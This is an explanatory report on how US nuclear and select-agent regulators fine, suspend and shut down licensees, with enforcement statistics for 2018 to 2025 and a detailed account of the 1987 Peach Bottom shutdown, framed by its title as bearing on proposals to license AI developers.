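# How often nuclear and select-agent regulators fine, suspend or shut down licensees, and what that implies for licensing AI developers

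## What the two regulators license and how they can punish

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors and the use of radioactive materials. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) registers laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Nobody may lawfully do this work without the regulator's permission, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. Proposals to license the companies that build the most capable AI systems often use one or both regimes as a model, largely because of this power to suspend or revoke permission. Whether they are good models depends on how often the regulators use that power, and against whom.

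The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the NRC its present form, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the source of its main licensing powers. Its licensees (companies or institutions that may operate only with its permission) range widely in size, from owners of power reactors to hospitals, universities and industrial firms that use radioactive sources to treat patients, run experiments or inspect welds. Fuel facilities, which enrich uranium or make it into reactor fuel, fall in between. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors under NRC oversight, including Palisades in Michigan, which had yet to restart.

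FSAP is smaller. The health and agriculture departments run it jointly, and at the end of 2024 it had 230 registration holders, which it calls registered entities. Each registration covers specific agents, rooms and lead scientists, so even a registered laboratory commits a serious violation if it keeps an agent in a room that its registration does not cover.

### The NRC's ladder

The NRC's Enforcement Policy sets out how the agency sanctions violations. Its latest revision took effect in February 2026, based on a draft that Chairman Wright approved with edits in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. Under that draft, NRC staff consider whether a violation caused harm, whether it could have caused harm, whether it hampered the NRC's oversight (through a false or missing report, for instance), and whether it was wilful. "Wilful" covers careless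 disregard of a requirement as well as deliberate violation. Staff then assign a severity level from IV, the least serious, to I, the most serious. A Level I violation might involve a safety system that failed when operators needed it to prevent a serious event. If the system was unable to work but was not needed at the time, the violation is Level II for an extended period and Level III for a relatively short one. A wilful violation typically rates at least Level III, whatever its consequences.

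The NRC rates most violations at power reactors by colour instead of severity level. Until February 2026, its policy defined green findings as having very low safety significance, white as low to moderate, yellow as substantial and red as high. The revision that the NRC (2026) announced that month kept the colours but dropped these descriptions, and NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records updated definitions of white and yellow in the staff manual. A coloured finding does not normally bring a fine unless the violation had actual consequences, so the NRC uses severity levels for real accidents, wilful conduct and obstruction of its oversight.

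The first formal sanction is the notice of violation, a written finding that a licensee broke a legally binding requirement. The licensee must normally reply, explaining why the violation happened, what it has done and will do to correct it, and when it will comply in full. Many violations do not lead to a notice. The inspector usually just records a Level IV violation or a green finding in a report if it was not wilful and the licensee corrects it in reasonable time. The NRC calls this a "noncited violation".

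The NRC calls anything more serious an escalated enforcement action. NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions* lists these as notices for violations at Levels I to III, notices for white, yellow or red findings, notices to individuals, civil penalties, and orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Of the 71 escalated actions in 2025, 56 were only notices, with no fine attached, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

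A civil penalty is a fine that an agency imposes without going to a criminal court. The NRC can fine a licensee up to $372,240 per violation, per day. NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) left that ceiling unchanged because a lapse in government funding had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index, which the yearly adjustment requires. The usual fine is lower and depends on the type of licensee and the severity level. These are the amounts in the draft that Wright approved; the reactor figures are based on the statutory ceiling and change with it.

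| Severity level | Actual or potential consequences | Base fine, power reactor | Base fine, hospital or research reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | $350,000 | $17,500 |
| II | Significant | $280,000 | $14,000 |
| III | Moderate | $175,000 | $8,750 |
| IV | Slight, but more than minor | Normally none | Normally none |

Staff then adjust the base amount for the licensee's conduct. They consider whether it has had another escalated action in roughly the past two years, whether it deserves credit for finding the problem itself, and whether it corrected the problem promptly and comprehensively. The result is no fine, the base fine or twice the base fine, though staff have some discretion to depart from it. A licensee with a clean recent record that quickly and thoroughly fixes a non-wilful Level III violation normally pays nothing. That rule probably accounts for many of the notices without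 fines. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 treats a high share of such notices as evidence that most licensees identify and correct violations themselves.

The NRC can impose very large fines only by charging for each day of a violation. It may do this for a violation at Level III or above if the licensee knew of the violation and had a clear opportunity to correct it but did not. At the maximum daily fine, a violation that lasted a year would cost the licensee about $136 million. But the NRC may set a lower daily amount, and its staff must consult the commissioners who head the agency before proposing daily fines. Under its policy, the NRC also does not intend to fine a licensee so heavily that it goes out of business or can no longer operate safely. When the NRC wants licensed work to stop, it issues an order.

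### Orders, and when they take effect at once

An order is a written directive to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, to stop a practice, or to take other action the NRC considers proper. An order that suspends a reactor's authority to operate is a shutdown order. The NRC can also issue an order banning an individual from the industry, either for a fixed period or permanently.

The policy ties a shutdown to "adequate protection" of the public, the standard that NRC licensing as a whole is meant to ensure. Compliance with the rules creates a presumption of adequate protection, but a breach does not automatically remove it, and the NRC may let a plant run in violation of a requirement if the added risk is not significant. The policy Wright approved contemplates immediate action, up to a shutdown, in two situations. The first is a violation so significant for safety that protection is no longer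 adequate. The second is a violation caused by a failure of the licensee's controls so significant that it puts in doubt the licensee's ability to ensure adequate protection, even if the violation itself matters less. The second ground lets the NRC act on its judgment of an organisation before any equipment fails.

A licensee ordinarily has an opportunity for a hearing before an NRC order takes effect. But under section 2.202 of the NRC's rules (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*, as of July 2026), the Commission may make an order effective immediately if it states its reasons and finds that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires" or that the violation, or the conduct behind it, was wilful. An order can also be based on "potentially hazardous conditions" or other sufficient facts, without alleging a violation.

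The procedure for contesting such an order favours the regulator. The licensee has 20 days, unless the order sets another period, to answer under oath and demand a hearing. It may also ask the presiding officer (the agency judge or panel hearing the case) to set aside the order's immediate effect, but it must present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must respond within five days and carry the burden of persuasion, but need only show "adequate evidence". The presiding officer may not pause the order in the meantime. A ruling for the licensee goes to the Commission and has no effect until the Commission acts. A reactor owner therefore cannot keep a reactor running simply by contesting the order within the agency.

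Safety Light Corporation, which held two materials licences for a site in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, challenged an immediate suspension of this kind. NRC staff suspended both licences with immediate effect on 10 December 2004, on two alternative grounds: the company had wilfully failed to make monthly payments into a trust fund for cleaning up the site, and its violation of a licence condition raised significant health and safety concerns. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) records that three administrative judges refused to set aside the immediate effect on 24 January 2005, when the licences had been suspended for about six weeks.

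Shutting down a power plant can create dangers of its own, because people depend on its electricity. NRC policy requires staff to consult the commissioners, who head the agency, before taking any action that requires balancing the safety and security implications of not operating against the hazards of continued operation.

Two softer instruments can produce similar results by agreement. One, the confirmatory order, makes binding what a licensee has agreed to do, usually after mediation. A licensee that consents gives up its right to a hearing and to judicial review of those terms. In 2024 the isotope producer Curium settled ten apparent violations this way, after a shipping cask left a shielded chamber with a highly contaminated component inside and contamination spread across the site. The NRC agreed not to cite the violations or impose a fine, and Curium agreed to wide-ranging changes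 in its programs and procedures.

A confirmatory action letter has less legal force than an order. It records a licensee's voluntary commitments, which may include staying shut until the NRC is satisfied, and the NRC can follow it with an order if the licensee breaks them. The NRC classes these letters as administrative actions, so it does not list them as escalated enforcement. A reactor can therefore stay shut for a long time under such a letter without being counted as a suspension in the yearly figures.

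### FSAP's ladder

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) sorts inspection findings into low, moderate and serious "departures" from the regulations. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* classes transcription errors in an inventory as low, for example, and failure to audit the whole stock when a lead scientist leaves as moderate. Inventory records so inaccurate that the laboratory cannot account for its material are serious.

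FSAP normally responds to any departure with an inspection report that requires corrections. If an entity has several moderate or serious departures, or keeps repeating old ones, FSAP treats them as a systemic failure. The entity must then either resolve every departure within 30 days of receiving the report or enter a corrective action plan, in which it follows FSAP's timetable and files progress reports. Entering the plan is voluntary. FSAP may also monitor the entity more closely, with extra inspections if it sees a need.

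An immediate action order is the first step that can stop work. FSAP uses it when a serious departure from the rules creates a danger that the entity can contain by immediately halting one activity or changing its practices. The order may include a partial suspension, which stops work with certain agents, by certain researchers or in certain rooms while other work continues. Typical triggers are failed filters on a laboratory's exhaust air, a broken decontamination system, or fewer than the three required security barriers around Tier 1 agents, which are subject to the tightest security rules.

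A full suspension covers the whole entity, which must stop all work with select agents but may keep its stocks in secure storage. FSAP may impose one if any departure from the rules presents an "imminent danger" to the safety of people, animals, plants or their products, or to the security of the agents themselves. It orders the suspension in a cease-and-desist letter, which the entity must accept. Revocation, the last step, ends the registration. FSAP reserves it for an entity that is unwilling or unable to meet the rules, to the point where it threatens safety or cannot keep the agents secure even in storage.

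FSAP can close a laboratory the same day its staff judge it dangerous, but it cannot fine anyone itself. It must refer the case to a body that can seek a fine or investigate a crime. The program's health side refers cases to the health department's inspector general, and its agriculture side refers them to an investigative office in the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. Either side may go to the FBI if it suspects a crime. Every full suspension leads to a referral, although the receiving body decides what to do with it. The statutory maximum fine, before adjustment for inflation, is $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for any other person, which includes a university or a company. The NRC can fine a licensee, stop its work, or do both over the same violation.

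### Punishing and stopping

A fine punishes a past violation, while a suspension is mainly a response to a danger that still exists. The size of a fine depends on the gravity of the violation and the licensee's conduct, and the licensee may owe it long after the hazard has gone. A suspension can last until the regulator believes the danger is over. The legal tests differ for this reason. The NRC can fine a licensee only for a violation, but it can order a licensee to stop because of hazardous conditions alone. FSAP's test for suspension depends on imminent danger and does not require that anyone acted in bad faith.

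Safety measures and punishments can overlap. The NRC may make an order effective immediately because a violation was wilful, even without a separate finding of danger, and a suspension imposed purely for safety still damages the licensee's finances and reputation. It may well cost the licensee more than any fine the regulator would have proposed. It also hurts people who broke no rule, such as a power plant's customers or scientists whose experiments end when their laboratory loses its registration. A fine initially falls only on the licensee, so a regulator can impose one without considering who else needs the licensee to keep working. The NRC's policy includes that consideration in the decision to stop a plant, while FSAP's published test for suspension refers only to the danger.

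## How often the NRC fines licensees or issues orders

The NRC took 503 escalated enforcement actions from 2018 to 2025, about 63 a year, and proposed a fine in fewer than one in four. The table uses the agency's yearly counts, with the 2023 fines as reported in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Reports Allegations Rise but Escalated Enforcement Actions Decline* (2024) and all the 2025 figures as reported in the firm's summary of the latest report.

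| Year | Escalated actions | Notices without a fine | Fines proposed | Total proposed | Orders without a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45 | 31* | 12 | $489,500 | 2 |
| 2019 | 57 | 35 | 13 | $732,250 | 9 |
| 2020 | 61 | 37 | 14 | $1,586,413 | 9 |
| 2021 | 60 | – | 20 | $510,000 to $585,000* | – |
| 2022 | 73 | 46 | 18 | $283,100 | 8* |
| 2023 | 63 | 48 | 11 | $297,750 | 4* |
| 2024 | 73 | 54 | 14 | $188,000 | 4 |
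| 2025 | 71 | 56 | 12 | $203,400 | 3* |

An asterisk marks a number calculated from published figures. The 2021 total is a range because the two five-year averages that Morgan Lewis quotes imply slightly different totals. In 2020, 2022 and 2024, the NRC also issued one order imposing a fine it had proposed earlier, so those rows add up to one less than the yearly total. The three actions unaccounted for in the 2025 row may also include such an order. Some actions are against individuals rather than companies, including 14 of the 73 in 2024.

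The NRC took more enforcement actions a few years earlier. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Escalated Enforcement Increased in 2022* (2023) reports more than 80 actions in both 2016 and 2017, and the NRC recorded only 45 in 2018. Reactors account for the longer decline. The NRC took 38 actions against reactor licensees in both 2014 and 2015 but only 19 in 2024, after a brief rise to 33 in 2020. Actions against users of radioactive materials fluctuated over the same decade without a clear trend, with 44 in 2014 and 53 in 2024.

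The dollar total of fines each year depends mostly on whether the NRC fined any reactors. In 2020 the NRC proposed 14 fines that averaged about $113,000. In 2022 it proposed 18, but they averaged less than $16,000. The agency attributes the difference to its fines in 2020 and 2021 against reactors, whose base amounts are far higher. A falling total is therefore weak evidence that the NRC has become more lenient toward licensees in general.

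### What a fine costs, and who pays

The NRC's 14 fines in 2024 averaged about $13,400, and its 12 in 2025 averaged about $17,000. The 2024 average is slightly misleading because the NRC counts fines by case number, and some notices cover two or three cases. It sent only 11 notices with fines that year, averaging about $17,100 each, and seven of them were for $9,000. The largest, $45,000, went to International Isotopes, an Idaho company that had imported, received and transferred special nuclear material (a category that includes plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the terms of its permissions. That fine was about an eighth of the maximum for one violation on one day.

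The average fine is small compared with a power reactor's revenue. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs at full power and sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $40,000 an hour, or $960,000 a day. The average fine in 2024 equals 20 minutes of that revenue, and the average in 2025 about 25 minutes. All the fines the NRC proposed in the eight years covered by the table, about $4.3 million in total, equal four and a half days of revenue.

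The licensees that paid these fines were much smaller businesses, so a fairer comparison uses the base fine for reactors. For a Level III violation that is $175,000, or between four and five hours of a reactor's revenue on the same assumptions. One lost day of operation costs the owner more than five such fines, so the financial threat comes mainly from the NRC's power to stop the plant.

The NRC fined no reactors in 2024 or 2025. Every fine in 2024 was against a user of radioactive materials, including hospitals, engineering firms and a West Virginia mining company. Many of the violations were failures to keep track of radioactive material. For example, Alliance HealthCare Services failed to secure stored material, and Yale-New Haven Hospital broke rules on disposing of it. NRC's *2025 Materials Action* (2025) describes a similar case at Saint Louis University, which was fined $9,000 after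 a dose of radium-223 ended up in the ordinary trash. Paramount Builders faced a fine of the same amount for using radioactive material for purposes its licence did not cover. NRC's *News Releases* (2025) includes a larger fine of $36,000 against Metro Cardiovascular Diagnostics.

The case of the aluminium manufacturer Alcoa shows how a routine fine comes about. Alcoa asked the NRC to amend its licence for a new radiation safety officer, the person responsible for a licensee's protective measures, but the new officer had not yet met the training requirements. According to Van Ness Feldman's *NRC Proposes $9,000 Penalty for Violations Associated with the Safe Use*, the NRC started from a base fine of $9,000 for a Level III violation and refused credit for corrective action because Alcoa had not restored compliance in time. It therefore proposed the full $9,000, which credit might have reduced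 to nothing.

Only one of the 14 fines in 2024 and two of the 12 in 2025 were for wilful violations.

### Why reactors rarely pay

In 2024 the NRC sent seven escalated notices to reactor operators. Four were for white findings, which normally don't lead to a fine unless they had actual consequences, and three were for Level III violations.

The 2025 findings illustrate the rule on actual consequences. NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* lists five white findings, three of which concern emergency diesel generators, which power a plant's safety systems if the electricity grid fails. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, the operator was slow to find and fix water leaking into a generator's lubricating oil. At Waterford in Louisiana, inadequate maintenance instructions left a generator unable to work. The NRC issued no fine for either finding. Whether a reactor owner is fined can depend partly on luck, because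 the same faults might have had actual consequences if the grid had failed at the wrong moment, and the NRC would then have considered a fine.

Misconduct by staff does not always lead to a fine either. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a senior radiation protection technician falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys, which the plant relies on to protect its workers. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a licensed operator repeatedly visited websites unrelated to work while on watch in the control room. The NRC issued a Level III notice in each case but no fine.

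### How mediation replaces a fine

A licensee facing a possible fine may be able to negotiate through a neutral mediator, who has no power to decide the case. The NRC can offer mediation before it holds a formal conference with the licensee about the apparent violations, after it proposes a fine, or after it imposes one but before the licensee requests a hearing. If the two sides agree, the NRC normally puts the terms into a confirmatory order.

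Curium's case over the contamination of its St. Louis site took this route in 2024. The company met the NRC for mediation on 5 and 6 March, and the NRC issued the order on 13 June. The case number dates from 2021, so the case had apparently been open for about three years. The ten apparent violations appear in the yearly statistics as a single order.

Any fine Curium avoided was probably not large. In the same year, the NRC proposed an $18,000 fine against International Isotopes for one Level III violation. If all ten of Curium's violations had been Level III and each had drawn the same fine, the total would have been $180,000, and probably less because the NRC often groups related violations. Curium may well have spent more on the wide-ranging changes it agreed to make. The NRC argues that mediation typically secures broader corrections than the ordinary process, which aims to restore compliance.

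The drawback is that a serious case can end without a formal violation. Mistras Group, another company that settled in 2024, faced an apparent violation for wilfully falsifying calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear power plants. The NRC neither cited nor fined it. The same was true of the year's remaining confirmatory order, against a company called Glow Rhino, and of a 2025 case in which the operator of the Quad Cities reactors in Illinois settled six apparent violations after staff left a reactor vessel valve in the wrong position. Some mediated cases do still include a fine, as two confirmatory orders did in 2022.

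### Which orders stop work

The NRC issued five orders in 2024, none of which suspended a licence. Three were the confirmatory orders with Curium, Mistras and Glow Rhino. Another banned David Huey, a manager at the testing firm Titan Inspection, from NRC-licensed work for three years for deliberately telling an employee to do radiography without the required second qualified person. Titan received a notice but no fine. The last order required Almonte Geo Service Group, a company in Puerto Rico, to pay a $17,500 fine that the NRC had proposed earlier.

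The NRC sometimes suspends the licences of companies that use radioactive materials. NRC's *Order Suspending License* (2019) suspended the licence of APINDE Inc., of Huntington, West Virginia, with immediate effect in August 2019, less than eight months after the company received it. NRC's *EA-03-177*, a case numbered in 2003, did the same to KTL Roudebush Testing of Kansas City and demanded information from the company. The third identified case is Safety Light, whose licences the NRC suspended in 2004 after the company missed payments into its clean-up fund.

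Three is a minimum, because NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees*, an index of cases since 1996, puts orders that modify, suspend or revoke a licence under a single label and gives no separate total for suspensions. The yearly counts set an upper limit for recent years. From 2018 to 2025, leaving out 2021, the NRC issued at most 39 orders without a fine across every kind of licensee, fewer than six a year. The nine counted in 2019 would include APINDE's suspension, but the counts also cover confirmatory orders and bans on individuals, which made up all four orders in 2024. Suspensions and revocations must therefore be a small part of the total.

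None of the three suspended companies ran a power reactor. Orders to shut down a working reactor are even rarer, and the best-known, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, was issued in 1987. This pattern is consistent with regulators being more willing to stop a licensee from operating when few people depend on it, but three cases are too few to show that. Materials licensees greatly outnumber reactors, so more of them would be suspended even if the NRC treated both groups alike. Small firms may also be more likely to neglect basic duties, as Safety Light did.

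The NRC can also suspend a permission shared by many companies, even if none of them has done anything wrong. In August 2023 it suspended the general licence (a standing permission that needs no individual application) for exporting certain nuclear materials to China for nuclear use. NRC's *2026 Materials Actions* records that International Bio-Analytical Industries received a notice of violation, but no fine, in May 2026 for breaching that order.

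### Compliance or leniency

The NRC interprets its many notices of violation without fines as a sign that licensees find and fix their own problems. Critics, including the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, have long accused the agency of enforcing its rules too gently, which would also lead to few fines.

The NRC's own rules weaken its inference. A licensee with no other non-wilful Level III violation in about two years can avoid a fine by correcting the problem, whether its own staff or an NRC inspector found it. Self-identification matters only when the licensee has had another such violation recently. Of the 54 notices without fines in 2024, 17 have no bearing on the question, because 13 went to individuals and four were for white findings, which rarely carry fines. The other 37 went to licensees, but the published totals do not separate the violations that licensees found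 from those that inspectors found.

Other figures that seem to favour the NRC have a similar weakness, because the agency accused of leniency also grades the findings. It issued no red findings for 12 years in a row up to 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. The NRC carried out 156 security inspections at power plants in 2025, which led to 59 findings of very low significance and only two escalated actions. These results are what one would expect of a safe industry, but they don't show whether the NRC is too lenient.

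During the pandemic in 2020, inspectors spent less time at plants and inspected smaller samples. As they returned, minor violations per reactor roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024 in two of the NRC's four regions, from about three to about six, and rose by around half in the other two. The NRC thinks the return of inspectors is the likely cause, which would mean that the 2020 count was low partly because inspectors saw less. This evidence covers only minor violations and does not show that inspectors missed serious ones. Counts also vary by region, with reactors in Region IV averaging 11 minor violations each in 2024 and those in Region II averaging fewer than five. Either the plants in Region IV perform worse or its inspectors are stricter.

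There is some direct evidence that the NRC holds back from penalising violations. NRC staff used their discretion to depart from the normal treatment of violations in 27 cases in 2023 and 13 in 2024, although discretion can increase a penalty as well as reduce it. In August 2024 the agency renewed a policy of not penalising certain breaches of its security rules for large radioactive components and for material in robust structures at power plants. In March 2024 its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, had recommended that the NRC add examples to its policy showing how severe different breaches of those rules are. Without examples, staff have more room to grade a breach too low or too high.

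Allegations of wrongdoing are harder to interpret. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* shows that the agency's criminal investigators opened 56 investigations in fiscal 2025, up from 38 in fiscal 2021. Discrimination investigations, which include those into retaliation against employees who report safety problems, rose from 11 to 23. But in 2024 no substantiated discrimination complaint led to an escalated action, and investigators found wilful misconduct in 9 cases and did not substantiate it in 41. Most of the complaints may have been unfounded, but retaliation is also difficult to prove because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal.

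Following licensees after the NRC decides whether to fine them would provide better evidence. If the NRC is right, those that receive a notice without a fine should seldom repeat the violation, even when inspectors look hard for it. Frequent repeat violations would support the critics, especially if similar licensees that paid fines did better. Outside reviewers could also grade a sample of old cases without knowing the NRC's decision. For reactors, measures that do not rely on an inspector's judgment, such as unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures, could show whether plants with few findings are safer.

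On present evidence, the low numbers come in large part from rules that exempt most reactor findings from fines and reward quick correction, and from mediation, which replaces some fines with orders. Neither reading explains all of them. Counting fines cannot show whether the rules are too lenient, because that depends on how well licensees behave afterwards.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which aims to speed up nuclear licensing, directs the NRC to revise its oversight of operating reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required a review of that oversight. As a first step, staff asked the commissioners in June 2025 to approve changes that would focus inspections on matters of greater safety significance, according to NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing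 Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to September 2025.

The NRC had already made a smaller change in May 2025, when it widened the use of a procedure for setting aside issues of very low safety significance. The procedure previously covered issues that did not clearly fall within the terms on which the NRC licensed a plant. It now also covers cases in which it is unclear whether the operator has broken a requirement.

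The number of escalated enforcement actions barely changed in 2025, falling from 73 to 71. Morgan Lewis counted 23 in the reactor category, four more than in 2024. One year is too short to judge the executive order's effect, particularly since many of the cases began before it.

The NRC first sought public comment on its February 2026 revision of the enforcement policy in December 2020. The comments it lists came from a consultancy, the industry's trade association and a uranium enrichment company. The revision removes the descriptions of the finding colours, adds a section on storage sites for spent fuel, and changes several examples of how severe particular violations are.

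The freeze on maximum fines has had little practical effect so far. The unchanged maximum applies from 1 June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). Inflation will slightly reduce the maximum's real value each year the freeze lasts, but the NRC's recent fines have been far below it anyway. The changes to inspection could matter more. If inspectors set aside more doubtful issues, recorded violations may fall even if plants are run as before, and later counts will be harder to compare with those up to 2024.

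## Peach Bottom, 1987: a reactor ordered to shut because its operators slept

The NRC's best-known shutdown order closed the Peach Bottom plant in York County, Pennsylvania, on 31 March 1987. The NRC acted because control room operators, who must respond at once if something goes wrong, were sleeping on shift. No equipment had failed. The plant's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, could each produce about 1,100 megawatts of electricity. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant and owned 42% of it, and other utilities owned the rest.

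### Warnings before 1987

Peach Bottom already had a poor record. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, counts eight notices of violation against the plant from 1970 to 1987 and $485,000 in fines.

On the night shift of 10 June 1985, an NRC inspector saw the operator at Unit 3's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and claimed he was pretending, to fool the inspector. The NRC held a conference with him and the company 11 days later, and the plant kept running. According to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American reactor owners fund to raise their own standards, concluded in December that the company's performance was still declining.

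Repeated fines did not stop operators at Peach Bottom from sleeping on duty. The NRC fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 over staff errors. In June 1986 the agency's periodic assessment of the plant described complacency about following procedures and found no evidence that managers were improving operations. That month the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, including withdrawing control rods in the wrong order while starting Unit 3. In February 1987 it fined the company again, over the dismissal of an employee who had engaged in legally protected activity, a category that includes raising safety concerns.

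### The order

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill 1987) set out round-the-clock shifts for inspectors from 27 March, with one inspector generally in the control room.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that for at least five months, operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers above them either knew and condoned it or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that operators had played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times'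 *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, issued the order a week after the tip. It gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3; Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. Both units had to stay in cold shutdown, with the reactor stopped and its water below boiling point, until the NRC decided otherwise.

Lochbaum (2018), in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, quotes Stello's finding that the company "knew or should have known of the unwillingness or inability of its operations staff" to follow the rules, and had failed to correct it. The NRC therefore lacked reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and Stello concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". The sleeping had gone on for months without an accident, so "immediate" must have meant that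 nobody could rely on the operators if an emergency began, not that an accident was about to happen.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) points out that the NRC had not closed the plant after its inspector saw the apparently sleeping operator in 1985. The NRC had evidence against only one man then, whereas in 1987 it had evidence of a habit that supervisors shared. Although the NRC bases at least one inspector permanently at every plant, it learned of that habit only through a tip. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a third-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector there. After the shutdown, the NRC began allowing inspections of power plants without advance notice.

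### Two years to satisfy the NRC

The company had to give the NRC a comprehensive plan for running the plant safely before it could propose a restart. It submitted its first attempt, the "Commitment to Excellence Action Plan", on 7 August 1987. In it, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, late training of replacement operators, an outdated station culture, and head office's slowness to recognise how serious the problems were.

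The NRC asked for more information twice, then put its review on hold in October. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives two main reasons. The company had not dealt with its inability to find and fix its own problems, and it had not shown how its proposed actions would remove the causes it had identified. In November the company submitted part of a new plan. The earlier plan had described "slowness" at head office, but the new one admitted that corporate management had "failed to recognize" the growing severity of the problems. The NRC welcomed that admission in a letter of 24 December.

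Pressure also came from the industry. In January 1988 the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a report on the restart and asked that the NRC get a copy. He called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In March the company's chairman and president both retired, and the senior vice president for nuclear power moved to a construction project at another plant. A new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, and a new head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill, submitted a revised plan in April that adopted some of the institute's recommendations. NRC staff accepted it in October. The closure and the institute's criticism overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change in leadership.

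The company also replaced the plant's whole chain of operations managers. It put a manager with an engineering degree in charge of each shift and began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. About half the new managers came from outside the company.

Most of the operators stayed. When the NRC approved the restart, 24 of the 39 control room operators had been there at the time of the shutdown order. NRC staff considered revoking licences but decided against it because the operators had retrained and had largely admitted their conduct, and because their experience was useful for safety. Staff also held managers largely responsible for the climate in which the sleeping spread. The shift superintendents lost their licences because the company had removed them from licensed duties.

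The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. One commissioner was abroad, and another abstained because he had once sat on the company's board. The NRC had no written criteria for deciding when a closed plant was ready to restart, although GAO judged its actions reasonable. Unit 2 stayed shut until 22 May 1989, almost 26 months after the order, and Unit 3 until 11 December, just over 32 months after it. The owners used some of that time for other work, including new recirculation piping in Unit 3, so the NRC did not cause all of the delay.

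### The fine and the cost of being closed

In August 1988, with the plant still shut, the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that this was the largest fine in the agency's history, ahead of a $900,000 fine against Toledo Edison over its Davis-Besse plant. The NRC also proposed fining 33 present and former operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first fines it had ever proposed against individual operators.

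NRC staff knew that the shutdown had already cost the company far more than the fine. The company reported that the shutdown cost it $58 million in 1987, or about $211,000 for each of the 275 days from 1 April to the end of the year, so the record fine equalled the cost of about six days of closure. By the time of the restart vote, the company's costs had reached about $250 million, 200 times the whole fine. That total included plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of the fine.

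The staff argued that a fine would deter other owners by making it more expensive to let safety deteriorate. It cannot have added much deterrence, since a company undeterred by a loss of $250 million would hardly worry about another $1.25 million. The fine was more useful as a formal judgment that managers had failed.

Some of the $250 million paid for improvements that the company kept, so not all of it was a penalty. An electric utility may also be able to recover the cost of replacement power from its customers, which would make a shutdown hurt the owner much less. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulated the company's electricity rates, considered this question for April 1987 as part of wider proceedings against the company. It later approved tests for deciding who was liable for the replacement power. The financial effect of an NRC order on the owner therefore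 depended partly on a state regulator.

### Was it the only shutdown order?

On 13 March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut or stay shut: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* is therefore wrong to call the Peach Bottom order the first and only time the NRC ordered a nuclear plant to shut.

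The problem was an error in a computer program used to design pipes that could withstand earthquakes. If the horizontal part of an earthquake put a load of 10 units on a pipe and the vertical part put a load of 8 in the opposite direction, the program subtracted one from the other and gave a total of 2. But it calculated the two loads separately, so engineers could not assume that they would cancel out. One accepted method adds their sizes, which gives 18, and another takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 12.8. Pipes designed for a load of 2 might break in an earthquake they were supposed to survive.

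The NRC learned of the error at a meeting on 8 March and discovered the next day that it affected all five reactors. Beaver Valley's owner shut it down on 9 March without waiting for an order. Surry 2 was already down for repairs, so the orders stopped at most three running reactors. The NRC ordered the owner of Surry 1 to shut it down within 48 hours and made the order effective immediately.

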